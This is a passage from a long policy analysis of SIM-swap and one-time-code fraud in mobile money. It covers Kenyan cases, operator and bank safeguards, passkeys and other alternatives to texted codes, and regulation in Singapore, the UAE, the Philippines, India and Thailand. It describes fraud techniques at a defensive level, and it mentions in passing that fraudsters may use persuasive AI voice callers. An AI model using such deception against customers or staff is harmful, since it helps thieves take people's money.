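The claim is still plausible because software of this kind would stop a failure the Princeton researchers found. Employees at two carriers moved numbers before the caller had passed any check. Kenya's regulator could test the claim by repeating the experiment with its own SIM cards and staff posing as thieves.

### Forty frauds in 750,000 swaps

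Safaricom's security chief, Nicholas Mulila, welcomed a fall in fraud to 40 cases in every 750,000 SIM swaps, according to Arekahme's *Safaricom Cuts SIM Swap Fraud to Record Low*. When fraud is this rare, even an accurate automated check will stop far more honest customers than thieves.

If Safaricom added a check that caught all 40 frauds but wrongly flagged 1% of the 749,960 legitimate swaps, it would stop about 7,500 honest customers, or 188 for every fraud caught. More than 99% of its alarms would be false. The table shows how these figures change with the share of legitimate swaps flagged.

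| Honest swaps wrongly stopped | Honest customers stopped | Honest customers stopped per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,500 | 188 |
| 0.1% | 750 | 19 |
| 0.01% | 75 | 2 |
| All of them (a delay for everyone) | 749,960 | 18,749 |

The 40 are presumably swaps that got past Safaricom's existing checks. Those checks may stop many more attempts, so the arithmetic applies to a new check added on top of them. As the existing checks improve, the new one would stop more honest customers for each fraud. If the 65% fall applied to this same rate, 14 frauds would remain, and the new check would stop 536 honest customers for each one.

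Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the delay costs the customers it stops. Stopping 188 customers to prevent a theft of $3,500, roughly what the woman in the United States lost, makes sense if the delay costs each of them less than about $19. For a theft of $100, the limit is 53 cents. A phone call to confirm the request might cost a customer less than that, but a day without her mobile wallet would cost her more.

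False alarms also give fraudsters a chance to persuade staff. Employees would have to help the 7,500 honest customers whom the software refused, and would meet 188 of them for each thief. They would learn that people who complain about a refusal are almost always telling the truth, so a patient AI caller with a sad story would have a better chance with them than with the software. The appeal therefore needs to require something a caller cannot provide over the phone, such as a fingerprint check in person.

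### What one employee can approve

If the operator requires a second employee to approve each replacement, a thief has to bribe two people. GSMA recommends sending requests to a central team instead of handling them in shops. The operator can supervise that team more closely, and if its members never speak to customers, callers can't persuade them to approve a fraudulent request.

A second approval adds little if both employees look at the same form, which can appear correct even if the frontline employee was bribed or deceived by a caller. The second employee needs different evidence, such as the location of the old SIM card or the number of failed requests on the account that month.

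A daily limit on replacements would stop a corrupt employee from selling them in bulk, but not from selling one to a thief with a rich target. GSMA also advises strict control of blank SIM cards, but this does not prevent eSIM swaps, which need no physical card.

### Warning the old SIM card

When a thief asks an operator to move a customer's number to a new SIM card, the customer's own phone often still works. GSMA advises operators to text a confirmation to the active SIM card. The ITU goes further in its technical report on SS7, advising operators to contact the current card by text, automated call or USSD message and wait for the owner to agree before making the swap.

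Beth and Joanne both got texts about swaps they had not requested and complained promptly, but their complaints did not keep the thieves out. The same happened in Kenya to Mercy Wairimu Kariuki, whose case reached the High Court. TechCabal's *Kenyan court holds banks, telcos liable over $34,000 SIM swap fraud* reports that she saw suspicious alerts on 6 February 2022 and told Safaricom's customer care that day, but the swap still went through. If the operator needs the customer's agreement first, a careless adviser can do less damage, because the swap cannot go ahead until she answers.

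If the software sends the confirmation request and waits for a reply, a bribed employee can skip it only by recording that the phone is lost. That option has to exist, because people who have lost their phones cannot reply. A sensible system would therefore require a longer wait and a stricter identity check when no reply comes.

A refusal sent from the old card should not be final either. A thief who has stolen the trader's handset can answer "no" when she applies for a replacement and keep her locked out of her own number.

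A persuasive caller could still get around this by talking to the customer instead of the operator. He could tell her that thieves are trying to take her number and that she must answer "yes" to stop them.

### Making the new card wait

The same ITU report suggests a general holding time of two to four hours between a request for a SIM card and its delivery. Because the wait does not depend on anyone's judgement, a fraudster cannot avoid it by bribing or deceiving an employee, provided no employee can shorten it. But the wait only gives the owner time to object, and the operator still has to act when she does.

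A hold of two to four hours may not be long enough. Mwanaspoti reported that thefts from mobile banking in Kenya often happen on Friday and Saturday nights, when a hold could start and end while the customer is asleep. A hold that always included some daytime hours would make honest customers wait longer but give the owner a better chance to notice a fraudulent swap.

A four-hour wait for all 750,000 customers would also leave them without service for a total of three million hours. A check that flagged 1% of them and held those swaps for a full day would reduce the total to 180,000 hours, about a seventeenth as much, but any thief it failed to flag would face no delay.

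An operator can instead restore phone service at once and delay only access to the money. Under Bob Collymore, its chief executive until 2019, Safaricom announced that it would temporarily suspend access to M-PESA funds whenever the SIM card on an account changed. Commsrisk's *Safaricom CEO Promises Biometrics and Mobile Money Suspension* suggested that this would discourage fraud by making it harder for thieves to withdraw the money before the customer could react.

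A suspension would soon cause trouble, since M-PESA handled about three transactions a day per active customer in the year to March 2026, based on totals in Techweez's *Safaricom Detected 1.25 Billion Cyberattack Attempts in 2026* (2026). A bank customer whose app stops working for a day can use her card or go to a branch, but someone whose only account is her wallet may be unable to buy food, pay for a bus ride home or accept a customer's payment.

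A low spending limit would be kinder than a complete suspension. Safaricom already charges nothing for transfers of up to KES 100 and shop payments of up to KES 200 (about $1.55), and these make up 36.8% of all M-PESA transactions. During the hold, a provider could let the customer receive money and make a few payments of that size with her existing PIN, while blocking PIN resets and new loans. She could still buy food and travel, and a thief could take only a few dollars. The limit would be too low for a trader who has to pay a supplier that morning, but the provider could lift it early after an in-person fingerprint check.

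A hold on the wallet does not protect the customer's bank accounts. Her bank's codes go to the new SIM as soon as it works, so the bank needs to know that the SIM has changed.

### The question a bank can ask

Safaricom developed a SIM-swap check that lets a bank find out when a customer's SIM card was last replaced before deciding how risky a payment is, as described in Nation's *Safaricom to monitor customers at ATMs in SIM swap fraud fight*. Six banks had signed up when Safaricom announced the service. According to the company, each bank gets a free monthly quota of checks and pays for any more.

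Having the bank check with the network when a SIM was last changed is probably the best defence against a bribed operator employee, because the check does not depend on his paperwork. To defeat it, he would have to alter or hide the date of the change, which is far harder than faking an identity check. The check is also automated, so there is no employee for a caller to persuade.

A bank checking for SIM swaps has to look back far enough to catch those that have already been reversed. Safaricom restored Kariuki's line at one of its shops on 7 February 2022, the day after the swap, but by the next morning thieves had taken KES 4.4 million ($34,000) from her account at Diamond Trust Bank. Much of the money seems to have gone after she had her number back. By then, checking only whether she controlled the number would have found no problem, but checking for changes over the past week would have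 shown both the swap and the restoration.

The base rates also make a recent SIM change weak proof of fraud. GSMA's *Fraud Detection in Mobile Insurance Claims* notes that a new SIM card may support an insurance customer's claim that she lost her phone. After a recent swap, a bank should therefore confirm the payment by some means other than a text. Refusing the payment outright would penalize customers who had only lost a phone.

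A bank whose customers use several operators needs to be able to check for SIM swaps with each of them. GSMA's Open Gateway programme gets operators to offer the same queries in the same form, and CAMARA, an open-source project, writes the specifications. Vonage, which sells a SIM-swap check to businesses, advertises that it follows both. In port-out fraud, the number moves to a different operator, and the bank will miss the change if that operator does not answer its query.

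Price could also limit the check. A bank with a free quota may save its queries for large transfers and skip the small payments that poorer customers depend on. A company that runs both the network and the wallet has less excuse for skipping the check, since it already holds the date of the last SIM replacement. Techweez reports that Safaricom also added fraud-detection and identity interfaces to the platform that outside developers use to connect to M-PESA, so smaller firms may get similar information.

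The ITU suggests that providers also compare the handset's serial number with the one on record, and its location with that of the account holder's phone. Safaricom offers banks a version of the location check for cash machines, which allows a withdrawal only if the customer is near the machine. But Safaricom probably locates customers by their SIM cards, in which case a thief who has swapped a customer's SIM would pass the check by standing at the machine. Banks therefore need to check for SIM swaps as well. The location check also means that a phone company tells banks where their customers are.

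These measures do not protect a customer who reads out a code to a caller, because her SIM card has not changed and the check finds no recent swap.

### What regulators and lawmakers require

The order that the FCC (2023) published in December requires American carriers to use secure methods to identify a customer before moving her number to a new device or provider, and to notify her immediately when anyone requests a SIM change or port-out. Meda adds that carriers may not rely on easily obtained information, such as a birthday, and must tell customers about failed attempts, which would have given Beth three warnings before the thieves succeeded.

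Carriers were due to start complying with some of the rules on 8 July 2024. On 5 July, the FCC granted part of a request from three trade associations and suspended all the rules, according to tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). The suspension was to last until the White House budget office had reviewed the paperwork involved and the FCC had announced a new date. Meda had seen no further update by August 2025. That account is now more than a year old, but readers can check the FCC's notices in the Federal Register to confirm whether the rules now apply.

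Kenya made unauthorised SIM swapping an offence in an amended cybercrime law, which President William Ruto approved on 15 October 2025. According to the Kenyan law firm Oraro, the penalty is a fine of up to KSh 200,000 (about $1,550), two years in prison, or both. The maximum fine is less than half of what the woman in the United States lost. The offence applies to someone who both causes the change and "unlawfully takes ownership" of the SIM card. This fits the thief better than the employee who made the change for him, though prosecutors might charge the employee as an accomplice.

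ARTICLE 19's *Memorandum on the Computer Misuse and Cybercrime (Amendment) Bill 2024* (2025) asked Parliament to narrow the SIM-swap offence significantly. Human Rights Watch objected to the law more broadly because it considers other provisions a threat to online speech. Neither the objections nor the new offence concern what the operators must do.

### Who bears the loss

Kenyan courts have done more to pressure operators. On 18 June 2026 the High Court upheld a ruling that Safaricom must pay Kariuki KES 2.63 million and Diamond Trust Bank KES 1.79 million, a split of about 60 to 40. Each company had argued that the other's failure broke the chain of responsibility. Justice Asenath Ongeri held that each independently owed Kariuki a duty of care.

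The bank argued that someone had entered the correct PIN each time and stayed under the daily limit of KES 2 million. Ongeri wrote that a bank "cannot hide behind a customer's PIN" when the transactions are so clearly out of the ordinary, and that the rapid transfers to unrelated accounts and phone numbers should have prompted further checks. Under this reasoning, banks cannot rely on the correct PIN in such cases, though it is their most common answer to customers who dispute a payment.

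It also gives the operator a financial reason to spend something on securing every replacement. Safaricom's share of Kariuki's case was 13 times the maximum fine for the thief. If all 40 victims in 750,000 swaps recovered as much from Safaricom as Kariuki did, the company would pay about KES 105 million, or KES 140 (a little over $1) per replacement. Few victims lose so much, so the true figure is lower.

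Earlier cases were less generous to customers. In one, thieves took KES 751,680 from a man's mobile-money accounts over several days after he lost his phone, while Safaricom failed to disable the SIM card in time, according to KICTANet's *Ruling serves Safaricom dilemma over customer losses on M-Shwari platform*. The High Court made the company pay KES 452,869 and left the customer to bear KES 292,812 of the loss. Nation's *Ruling serves Safaricom dilemma over customer losses on M-Shwari platform* reported that the judge held him responsible for whatever the thieves withdrew before he notified the police.

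A rule like that encourages people to report quickly, but it is harsh on SIM swap victims, whose phones have just stopped working and who may think the network is down.

Pennah Wanjiru lost Sh21,000 in April 2016 after a caller posing as Safaricom staff asked for her PIN. Eight years later she lost her case and had to pay Safaricom's costs (Kamau, 2024, *Safaricom not to blame for sim swap theft*). In *Wachira v Safaricom Company Limited* (Kenya Law, 2024), a man complained that someone had registered a number under his identity card and borrowed money with it, which damaged his credit record. The court held that this did not automatically make Safaricom liable.

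These cases do not directly contradict the Kariuki ruling, because Wanjiru's caller asked for her PIN and Wachira never lost a number. But a customer cannot easily tell in advance which kind of case she has, and Kariuki waited more than four years for her result. Few people who have lost $100 would go to court given that uncertainty and delay, so lawsuits mostly protect customers with large balances.

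In the United States, T-Mobile had to pay $33 million in March 2025 over a cryptocurrency theft that followed a SIM swap in 2020. Some accounts call the payment an award, while Meda calls it a settlement. Either way, it does not bind a court in another customer's case. It shows carriers how much one careless SIM replacement can cost them, but it does little for a prepaid customer with $50 in her account.

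Since December 2024, Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has set rules for who bears some scam losses. A bank that fails in any of its listed duties pays the customer. If the bank met its duties but the telecom operator did not, the operator pays. If neither failed, the customer bears the loss. Customers don't have to prove negligence in court, which makes the scheme far more useful for small sums. But it covers phishing through fake websites, and the operators' duties concern scam texts. A similar list of duties for SIM replacement could include sending a notice to the old SIM, temporarily freezing the mobile money wallet and answering banks' queries about replacements.

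Telecoms and banking usually have different regulators, so someone would have to write and enforce such a list for both industries. ITU's *Security recommendations to protect against DFS SIM related risks* (2022) advises the telecoms regulator and the central bank to sign an agreement on SIM swaps. Without one, each regulator can reasonably treat SIM-swap theft as the other's responsibility, much as Safaricom and Diamond Trust Bank did in court.

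## Replacing the text-message code

A bank that asks a mobile operator about recent SIM changes still depends on the operator's records. It can reduce that dependence by recognising the customer's phone instead of her phone number. Regulators in several countries now want banks to rely less on texted codes. The alternatives to these codes protect against different kinds of theft, and most need a smartphone.

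### Codes that the phone calculates

An authenticator app generates a six-digit code on the customer's phone, so the bank doesn't have to text one. When the customer sets up the app, her phone and the bank store the same secret key. Each time she logs in, the app calculates a code from the key and the current time, and the bank's server does the same calculation and compares the results. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), time-based codes must change at least once every two minutes.

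A SIM swap does not give a thief these codes, because the key is stored on the customer's phone and is not tied to her number. There is also no text to intercept. But she can still read the code to a caller or type it into a fake website as easily as a texted code.

GCash, a Philippine e-wallet, began a similar change on 22 June 2026, replacing texted codes with in-app codes for eligible users, according to Tabios (2026) in *GCash to launch in-app OTPs starting June 22 to combat scams*. This should help against SIM swaps and interception. It will help less against fraudulent callers, unless the app also tells customers what each code will do.

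### Approval in the bank's app

A bank can instead ask the customer to approve a request in its own app on her phone. The request travels over the internet to a phone the bank already knows, so a thief who has taken over her number does not receive it. The app also has room to show the payee and amount.

NIST no longer accepts the simplest version, in which the customer compares a number in the app with one on the login page and taps a button. Attackers learned to send repeated requests until the victim approved one to make the requests stop. The customer has to copy the number from one screen to the other. Letting her pick it from a short list is not enough, because she might guess.

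Copying a number shows that the customer is taking part in a login, but someone else may have started it. A thief who has her password can log in on his own laptop, phone her and tell her which number to enter. Okta found callers doing something similar, using fake pages to prepare victims for the approval request. NIST does not count these approvals as phishing-resistant either.

### Why a passkey leaves nothing to read out

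A passkey replaces the code with a calculation that the customer never sees:

1. While logged in to her bank, the customer asks to create a passkey. Her phone generates two linked keys, sends the public one to the bank and keeps the private one. It stores the private key under the bank's web address.
2. At her next login, the bank's server sends a random number, called a challenge, that it will not use again.
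3. The phone checks the address of the site making the request and looks for a passkey stored under that address.
4. The customer unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint, her face or a PIN. The phone does this check itself.
5. The phone uses the private key to calculate a signature for that challenge and sends it to the bank.
6. The bank checks the signature with the public key. Only the matching private key could have produced it.

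If a caller asks for her code, she has none to give. She could tell him the PIN from step 4, but it works only on her phone, which is why NIST accepts a PIN as short as four digits here.

A fake website fails at step 3 because the phone finds no passkey for its address, even if the thief passes on a genuine challenge from the bank. The customer does not have to notice that the address is wrong. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Warnings and training courses do not meet that definition because they depend on the customer being vigilant.

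Passkeys also limit the damage if someone breaks into the bank's systems. The bank stores only public keys, which cannot produce a signature, whereas authenticator apps require it to store a copy of every customer's secret key.

Many phones copy passkeys to the owner's cloud account so she can use them on a new phone. NIST permits this at its middle level of security but not at the highest. The security of the passkeys then depends on how well the cloud company protects her account. If the company lets someone in with only a texted code, a thief could use a SIM swap to get her passkeys.

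### Letting the network or the SIM card confirm the number

In silent verification, the mobile operator confirms a customer's number without sending a code. When she enters her number in a wallet app, the app connects to her operator over mobile data. The operator knows which SIM card the connection comes from, so it can tell the wallet provider whether the number matches.

Silent verification would stop the thief who tries to open the market trader's wallet on his own phone. The check fails because his connection comes from his own SIM card, and he has no reason to phone her for a code. After a SIM swap, however, the check passes, because the operator's records correctly show her number on his card. A provider that uses silent verification therefore also needs the SIM-swap check.

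The silent check suits apps on the customer's own phone better than logins on a laptop, and it needs a mobile data connection. If the provider texts a code whenever the check fails, a thief can make it fail on purpose to trigger the text.

SIM binding ties an app to the SIM card that was in the phone when the customer enrolled. If someone removes or changes the card, the app stops working until the provider links it again. Some apps make the link by having the phone send a text to the provider, so the customer receives no code she could give away. A caller could still try to get her to send the linking text for his own app.

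A thief who learns the trader's PIN cannot use it in an app on another phone, and after a SIM swap his card still does not match the one the provider has on record. But honest customers replace their SIM cards too, so the provider must have a way to link a new one, which the thief can also request.

The table shows how far each method prevents the three losses once the customer has enrolled and the provider has stopped accepting texted codes.

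| Method | Code told to an impostor | Number taken over | Text intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from an app | No | Yes | Yes |
| Approval in the bank's app | Partly: she can approve the thief's request | Yes | Yes |
| Passkey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silent verification | Yes, when someone enrols an app | No | Yes |
| SIM binding | Mostly: she can be talked into linking his phone | Only until he links his new card | Yes |

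### NIST's position on texted codes

NIST still allows codes sent by text or phone call, but they are the only method it currently classifies as restricted. An organisation that uses them must assess and accept the risk, and acknowledge that it will probably grow. It must also warn customers, offer them at least one unrestricted method, and plan for NIST to stop accepting texts. At the middle level of security, where a login needs two factors, it must offer a phishing-resistant method.

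A bank could follow all these rules and still text codes to customers who prefer them. NIST allows this because some government services for the public still need the method.

NIST is stricter about email and bars services from using it to send login codes, partly because a thief may need only a password to read someone's mailbox. The ban does not cover emailed codes for recovering an account, the kind thieves used against Ian in Britain.

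### What regulators have ordered

**Singapore** made an early but limited change. On 9 July 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the country's banking association announced that, within about three months, the major retail banks would stop using one-time passwords for account logins by customers who had activated a digital token, a login key inside the bank's app. Other customers could keep their codes.

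**The United Arab Emirates** went much further. A central bank notice of 23 May 2025 bars financial institutions from using a texted code, an emailed code or a password as the only check for a transaction or account setup, according to OneSpan's *Learn about the CBUAE’s new regulatory requirements*. For online card payments, the notice rules out texted codes even as a second factor, according to a longer OneSpan paper (2025). OneSpan sells the kind of technology the notice requires, so it has a commercial interest in a strict rule, but its account is more precise than the news coverage.

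UAE banks began phasing out texted and emailed codes on 25 July 2025, according to Al Amir's *UAE banks to stop sending OTPs via SMS and email*. Khaleej Times' *No more OTPs* (2026) gave the end of March 2026 as the deadline for all licensed institutions to stop using these codes for banking transactions. OneSpan, however, reads the rule as still allowing banks to combine a text with another factor for some purposes. The difference matters to anyone copying the rule, because a complete ban makes no allowance for customers without a smartphone.

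**The Philippines** set its rules in Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Circular No. 1213* (2025). Under the circular, institutions "should limit" authentication methods that customers can share with outsiders or that outsiders can intercept. This is milder than the headlines, which called the circular the end of texted codes. It requires strong authentication from institutions that offer advanced electronic payment services and handle at least 75 million pesos (a little over $1 million) a month in online transactions. They can choose among biometrics, behavioural checks such as typing speed, passwordless methods such as passkeys, and checks that become stricter when something looks unusual.

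Newsbytes.PH's *BSP deadline for stronger digital banking authentication takes effect* (2026) gives the deadline as 25 June 2026 and reports that the rule covers all digital banks and most large commercial banks, but only some rural and cooperative banks. E-wallets above the threshold must also comply, which makes this rule the most relevant of the five to mobile money. Texted codes remain acceptable for lower-risk activities. GMA's *Why are OTPs being replaced?* lists activities that may count as high-risk, including transfers to other people, card payments, enrolment in digital banking and changes to a customer's phone number or device.

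The Philippine list of biometrics includes voice recognition, which NIST prohibits as a login method. That caution is justified, since commercial software can now produce convincing synthetic voices. NIST accepts a face or fingerprint only in combination with a device the customer has, and requires services to offer a non-biometric alternative.

**India** kept texted codes. The Reserve Bank of India's 2025 directions, which took effect on 1 April 2026, list them as an acceptable authentication factor. Unless the customer presents a card in person, at least one of the two factors must be unique to the transaction. Some payments, such as small contactless ones, are exempt.

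An Indian bank that breaks the directions must fully compensate customers for any resulting loss. But a password and a texted code can satisfy the two-factor rule, so a customer who gives both to a fraudulent caller may get nothing under this provision.

**Thailand** has so far only proposed a ban on texted codes for approving transactions. The Bank of Thailand published the draft on 23 July 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, *Bank of Thailand Proposes New Digital Channel Security Standards* (2026). The draft would allow an app tied to the customer's phone, or a software or hardware token. It would also extend existing rules for banks and e-money providers to internet banking and to some card companies and lenders. Public comments closed on 24 August.

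| Country | Date of rule | Deadline | What happens to texted codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | July 2024 | About October 2024 | End for logins by customers with a digital token |
| UAE | May 2025 | End of March 2026 | Barred as the only check, and barred completely for online card payments |
| Philippines | May 2025 | 25 June 2026 | Larger institutions need stronger checks for high-risk transactions |
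| India | September 2025 | 1 April 2026 | Remain acceptable as one of two factors |
| Thailand | Draft, July 2026 | None yet | Would end for approving transactions |

These rules apply only to institutions in the five countries, so they don't protect customers in sub-Saharan Africa, where most mobile money is used. Adopting the UAE's rule there would barely affect the trader's everyday payments, which involve no texted code. It would have more effect on app enrolments, PIN resets and card payments.

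### After the deadlines

Most UAE customers seem to have switched on time. Shortly before the March deadline, banks told Khaleej Times that a majority had already moved to in-app approvals. Husain's *UAE banking explained* describes how customers now confirm online payments with a fingerprint or face check in the bank's app.

Al-Minshawi (2026) reports in *UAE banks drop SMS OTPs and switch to biometric verification* that by October 2026 the banks were suspending app access for customers who had not completed face and iris checks. This fits badly with NIST's requirement for a non-biometric alternative. Someone whose only account is on her phone would lose much more from a suspension than a customer who can use a bank branch.

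Since the notice came out in May 2025, bank customers in the UAE have also been entitled to a full refund for fraud on online card payments that a bank confirmed with a texted code, according to OneSpan. Al-Minshawi reported in Arabic, in *«المركزي» يُلزم البنوك بتعويض المتعرضين لاحتيال نتيجة إرسال «أو.تي.بي» فقط* (July 2026), that the central bank requires banks to compensate customers defrauded through a texted code alone. Institutions are supposed to protect customers with a fingerprint, a face check or verification in the official app.

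This approach is simpler than the Kenyan one, in which courts decide years later who was careless. It also gives the bank a reason to replace the weak method even for customers who do not ask. It is still unclear whether the approach has reduced theft, because thieves may have moved elsewhere, and the number of people who have switched does not measure that.

Fraud figures published in the Philippines since its deadline do not show whether the new rule has reduced fraud. The Bank of the Philippine Islands, citing industry data, said social engineering (deceiving customers) accounted for 39% of fraudulent transactions and 36% of losses so far in 2026. Phone calls made up 21.3% of reported incidents and fraudulent texts 3%, according to *Social engineering drives 39% of PH banking fraud* (Quiambao, 2026). The figures came out in October, so more than half of the period they cover fell before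 the rule took effect.

These figures are also shares, and a share can rise while the number of thefts falls. If the rule stopped every SIM swap and changed nothing else, deception would account for a larger share of the remaining fraud. The 39% combines customers who revealed information with customers who sent money themselves. Stronger logins should reduce the first kind of fraud but do little about the second, so a useful series would count them separately.

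Two surveys from the same months are even less useful for judging the rule. Cybercrime affected a record 8% of Filipino families in June 2026, the month of the deadline, so that figure is a baseline for later comparisons (Newsbytes.PH, 2026, *Cybercrime victimization hits record 8% as lawmaker seeks easier reporting*). The Global Anti-Scam Alliance asked about scam attempts, which are much more common than losses, and found that 84% of Filipino adults had encountered one in the past year and that fraudsters were increasingly using e-wallets (Quiambao, 2026, *84% of PH adults encountered scams in past year*).

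Thailand's 2024 rules on mobile banking offer the best hint of what to expect. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, they significantly reduced fraud by apps that drain victims' accounts, but fraudsters then moved to internet banking and to providers the rules did not cover. The firm gives no figures, but a regulator that strengthens logins at large banks should expect more fraud attempts against small ones, some of which the Philippine threshold leaves out.

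### Enrolling a phone, and getting back in without one

Before any substitute can protect a customer, the provider has to determine which phone is hers, and many do this by texting a code. Philippine banks may still text codes to confirm that a number belongs to a customer, according to Commsrisk's *Philippines to Phase Out SMS OTPs for Bank Transactions*.

This can undo the benefit. If the trader reads out one enrolment code, and the provider asks only for that and her PIN, the thief's phone becomes the trusted device. He can then approve payments with his own fingerprint, and the provider will see a well-protected login.

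A provider can reduce this risk by requiring approval from the old phone, or by checking an identity document in person if the old phone is gone. The Philippine circular also requires a 24-hour pause on transactions after a change of phone number, email address or registered device. An institution may shorten the pause if it uses strong authentication, but it is then responsible for what goes wrong. The Thai draft would require similar cooling-off periods and temporary limits, and a notice to the customer through a separate channel. As with holds after a SIM replacement, a pause helps only if the customer notices the change and can reach someone.

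Account recovery raises the same problem, because people often lose their phones. A customer with a passkey on two devices can use the other one, but many mobile-money customers own a single phone or share one. NIST's guidelines describe another option, a recovery code that the customer saves when she opens the account. A printed code costs almost nothing and still works if she loses her phone, but a fire could destroy it or a relative could steal it.

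A provider that offers passkeys but keeps texted codes as an alternative is not much better protected against a determined thief, because he will choose the texted code. Singapore handled this well by ending texted codes for customers who already had something better, while letting other customers keep them.

### The customer who approves the payment herself

A caller tells a customer that thieves are in her account and that she must move her savings to a safe one. She opens the genuine app on her own phone, enters the account number he gives her and confirms with her face. The passkey, SIM and biometric checks all pass because she is the customer.

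The Thai draft would require a face check for transfers above 50,000 baht (about $1,490). The check would stop a thief who has a customer's unlocked phone, but not one who has persuaded the customer to make the transfer. It would also almost never apply to mobile money, where 50,000 baht equals about 88 average transactions.

As passwords and codes become harder to steal, more thieves will probably ask victims to send the money themselves. AI agents suit this work because software has roughly matched human callers in experiments. Banks need defences that work after the customer has proved who she is.

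The Philippine circular requires larger institutions to watch for unusual transactions, such as many transfers to the same few recipients, and allows them to hold disputed money while they investigate. It also says institutions should let a customer check the name of the person she is paying. If the name differs from the one the caller gave her, that may be the best warning she gets, although the caller can invent an explanation.

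The main payment platforms must also give customers a "money lock", which sets aside part of the balance so that nobody can move it digitally. The circular lets customers unlock it at a branch or through strong authentication online. Only the branch visit gives much protection against persuasion, because a caller who can talk a customer through a transfer can talk her through unlocking her savings online first. A trip to a branch gives her time to think and a chance to mention the call to someone.

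### A weak code or no code

Texted codes seem to do some good despite their many faults. Thousands of fraudsters paid OTP Agency to get past them, which they would not have done if a stolen password were enough. Without a second factor, anyone who found a customer's password on a criminal forum could use it to get into the account.

A texted code does harm when it replaces another check instead of adding to it, as when a wallet resets a PIN by text. For customers with no better method, the sensible rule is to use the texted code along with a password or PIN, never instead of one.

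Banks should therefore make sure customers have a substitute that works for them before withdrawing text-message codes. Customers left without one will either lose access or fall back on a password alone.

### What could work on a basic phone

The market trader cannot install an authenticator app or create a passkey on her handset. Her USSD payments already have two factors, so she mainly needs protection when someone tries to enrol an app, reset her PIN or replace her SIM card.

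The cheapest improvement would be to let a customer switch off features she does not use. If she has no smartphone, her provider could refuse every attempt to open her wallet in an app until she asks in person for app access, just as Safaricom lets customers block agents from replacing their SIMs. A caller could then neither get a code from her nor open her wallet in an app. This would also stop an AI voice agent, however persuasive, as long as nobody can remove the block by phone.

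For PIN resets, a provider could give a customer a card with a printed list of codes. NIST allows such lists if each code has at least six digits and works only once. Neither a SIM swap nor intercepting her texts would reveal the codes. She could still read one to a fraudulent caller, so the provider would have to ask for them rarely, and preferably only in a shop.

Instead of texting an enrolment code, the provider could also open a USSD menu on the customer's phone, tell her that someone is trying to use her wallet on another handset, and ask whether to allow it. She would have no code to pass on, and a thief's request would fail if she did nothing. But NIST stopped accepting this kind of simple approval, since a thief could repeat the request until she gave in. The provider would need to limit the number of requests. The method would also fail after a SIM swap, because the question would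 go to the thief.

A hardware token, a small device that displays codes, would work without a phone, and the Thai draft accepts such tokens. But reported mobile-money fraud in Ghana comes to about 20 cents a year per active account, so a provider could not justify buying every customer a token that costs several dollars. It could justify tokens for agents, such as the one in Marsabit who allegedly lost $9,000.

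Operators, unlike banks, could also use the SIM card itself to approve payments. The card is a small computer, and M-PESA's original menu ran on it. An operator could store a private key on the card and have it sign each payment after the customer enters her PIN, which would work on a basic handset. A replacement card would hold a different key, so the provider could reject its payments until the customer had proved her identity in person. The key would not protect her from a caller who persuaded her to pay. The operator would also have to issue new cards to millions of people, though it could start with customers who come in for a replacement.
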